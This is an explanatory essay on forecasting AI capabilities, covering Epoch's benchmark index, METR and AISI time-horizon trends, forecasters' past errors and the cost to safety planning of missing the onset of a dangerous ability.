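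An index value has no meaning by itself. To interpret it, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model with a given index value. Such a curve has the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(I − D)))

where I is the model's index value, D is the value at which a model would score 50%, and α is the steepness. The table shows two invented benchmarks with D = 150. The rows are 15 points apart, since the best index value has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year.

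| Index value | Steep benchmark (α = 0.3) | Gradual benchmark (α = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 140 | 5% | 31% |
| 155 | 82% | 60% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 83% |

The index rises by the same amount every year. The gradual benchmark is easy to extrapolate, but the score on the steep one goes from almost nothing to 82% within two years. A forecaster who knows D and α can predict this jump from the index, but estimating D and α requires models that have already begun to score on the benchmark.

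FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, behaved like the steep benchmark. The best model scored about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. At its usual rate, the index would have risen by about 17 points over that period, so the increase in score implies an α of about 0.4. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026 with 43 problems instead of 50, but the corrections can't explain most of a 93-percentage-point increase.

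The smooth trend of the index hides jumps like this one, as any average over tasks does. An average can also hide lasting differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed the company's research tasks without help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An average of the three would be a poor forecast for any of them.

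### How steady are the trends?

METR fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, so the fitted horizon doubles at regular intervals. It found that this curve fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But the doubling time depends on which models are included. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table extends each trend from 320 minutes, METR's estimate at the time for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model released in November 2025.

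| Data in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 1,612 hours |

In two years, models would be able to do tasks that take a person less than two working weeks if the slowest trend continues, or about forty working weeks if the fastest does. The curve can't show whether progress has really sped up or recent models have done well by chance, so forecasters have to judge that.

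The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Before January 2026, METR used a smaller set of tasks, on which the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. On the new set, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks that the new tasks are better, but that their slightly different range of difficulty also slightly changes the trend.

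Measurements are least certain for the newest models, which are the ones forecasters care about most. In January, METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In March 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced this to about 7 hours, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them. When METR instead counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's results had improved. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more successes on long tasks.

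Around the same time, METR fixed a modelling mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

A tenfold increase in horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was 3.6 minutes on METR's scale, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 may have come from crossing this easy stretch. The easy stretch can't explain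 growth beyond 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty rises almost steadily again.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a related concern, that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. It argues that, once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. That goes too far, because the increases must also come at the right pace. But with so few tasks and such wide error ranges, models could progress at quite different speeds and still seem on trend.

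In November 2026, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

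### When the trend itself changes

The clearest case of a trend that did not last comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures AI models' time horizons for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

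AISI had checked whether the 4.7-month figure depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the next two models were still well above the trend. AISI calls the curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

It is also unclear how far above the trend the two models were. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. As on ARC-AGI-3, measured ability depends partly on the test setup.

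The Epoch index has been steadier, but it may be speeding up too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra.

One possible reason for such an acceleration is that developers now use AI systems to build better ones. METR staff examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

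If METR is right, a law based on training compute would have missed the change too, unless it included the improvement in methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

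### How well have forecasters done?

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she went higher because recent progress seemed faster. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too low, because METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

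Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours. Over that period, the long-run trend would have raised the horizon to about 6.5 hours and the fast trend since 2024 to about 9 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement is compatible with either trend. Cotra said she did not take the exact number literally.

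Forecasts of single benchmarks have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that the median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14%, while the measured score was 33%. This is only one benchmark, and on a steep one, a timing error of a few months can make a forecast far too low or too high. In the table of invented benchmarks, a model with an index value of 144 would score 14% on the steep one, and a model with a value of 148 would score 35%. If the index rises 15 points a year, that four-point increase takes about three months.

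Other critics think forecasts are too high, because they extrapolate benchmarks that overstate what models can do at work. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's graph, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's own figures partly support him:

| Human time for the research task | Agents' success rate, March 2026 | Agents' success rate, October 2026 |
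|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can convert these rates into rough horizons by treating the two groups as tasks of three and six hours and using METR's equation. The 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October. Both figures are far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in March, but the horizon doubles about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon barely changes, from about 13 to 17 minutes. This agrees with Naam's observation that progress at this success rate has been slow, but the estimate is weak because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data.

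Agents at OpenAI can finish much longer tasks than before, but their reliability on short ones has improved much more slowly. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while research inside a company depends on unwritten knowledge and on goals that are hard to check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Anyone forecasting the effects of AI on research should therefore extrapolate from results on real research tasks, as long as developers continue to publish them.

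### Do developers publish their own predictions?

Developers could make better forecasts than outsiders, because they know how much compute a training run will use and have their own small models. More than three years ago, OpenAI said it hoped to register more predictions like those for GPT-4, but neither it nor any other leading developer appears to have since published one before a large training run.

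Developers seem to forecast AI capabilities privately. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report on Anthropic, lists forecasts of future models' metrics among the internal data that METR staff were allowed to see. The public does not know what Anthropic predicted or how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

According to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, OpenAI recently released figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved over time. It asked other developers to do the same and proposed perplexity as a way to track the pace of progress. Since perplexity is another way of expressing loss, these figures could help outsiders with the first step of a two-step forecast, though not with the harder second step.

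A developer may have commercial reasons not to announce what its next model will be able to do. It could instead give its predictions to an outside evaluator before training and allow the evaluator to publish them, with their errors, once the model is released. Safety teams would learn much more from a record of twenty such forecasts, including the failures, than from one successful example.

### What it costs to miss an onset

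If a developer expects a dangerous ability too early, it spends money on safeguards before they are needed or delays a harmless model. If it expects the ability too late, it may release the model before anyone has prepared for the danger. The developer cannot undo that mistake if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. In November 2026, for example, Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each.

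Because releasing a dangerous model can do far more harm than delaying it, a developer should not wait until a dangerous ability is likely before taking precautions. If releasing the model without safeguards would do fifty times as much harm as a delay, the delay is worthwhile once there is more than a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. A forecast with a wide error range can be enough for that decision, but it has to be about the dangerous ability itself. A developer can't work out the chance that a model can design a pathogen from a forecast that the Epoch index will reach 180.

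Developers and governments also need time to prepare, and a faster trend gives them less of it. Suppose defenders need six months to get ready for models with a certain cyber horizon. If horizons double every 8 months, they have to start preparing when the best model reaches 60% of that level. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they have to start at 41%. Defenders who relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have started at 60%. If the February estimate was right, they would have had only three and a half months, and less if Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked the start of an even faster trend.

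Since nobody can rely on forecasts of when a capability will appear, developers and outside evaluators test models directly, during training and afterwards. They need to test more than once because a model can change before and after its release, and a test of an early version can underestimate a later one. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the one that no model had completed before.

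Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, and it does not cover every important model. A safety margin therefore has to allow for progress before the next test and for abilities the testers failed to bring out. In its network simulations, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, forty times its usual limit, and thought they would probably do better with more. If a developer responds only when a model reaches the dangerous level in a test, users with bigger budgets may already have got the model to that level.

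### Are aggregate trends enough?

Forecasts of overall trends are probably good enough for many plans. A government deciding whether to hire more cybersecurity staff does not need to know which attack a model will manage first. AISI's trend was too slow, but its direction was right, and anyone who acted on it would have been better prepared than someone who assumed no change. Tasks on which models are far behind may follow a similar trend. METR found exponential trends in other domains too, at different levels. If time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and both double every four months, computer use is roughly two years behind.

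This argument depends on the trends running in parallel, and it works best for broad areas of work where models already have some success. The abilities that worry safety teams most are often narrow. Such an ability can depend on one missing skill or, like success on the FrontierMath problems, go from nearly absent to nearly complete in little more than a year. An ability can also lag while the aggregate measures keep rising, as shown by AI's failure to design a useful test at METR. A safety team that knows only the aggregate could therefore overestimate or underestimate a narrow ability.

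The two kinds of evidence become easier to combine once a few models begin to succeed at the dangerous task. A forecaster can then fit that task's score to an index, as Epoch does for ordinary benchmarks, and use the trend in the index to estimate when the score will reach a dangerous level. Before those first successes, the forecaster has to rely on more specific evidence, such as fine-tuning small models on the task or measuring its component skills. Fine-tuning let Snell and colleagues predict when an ability would appear, but only for models trained with up to about four times more compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, this method gives at most a year's warning, and only for an ability that somebody has already thought to test.
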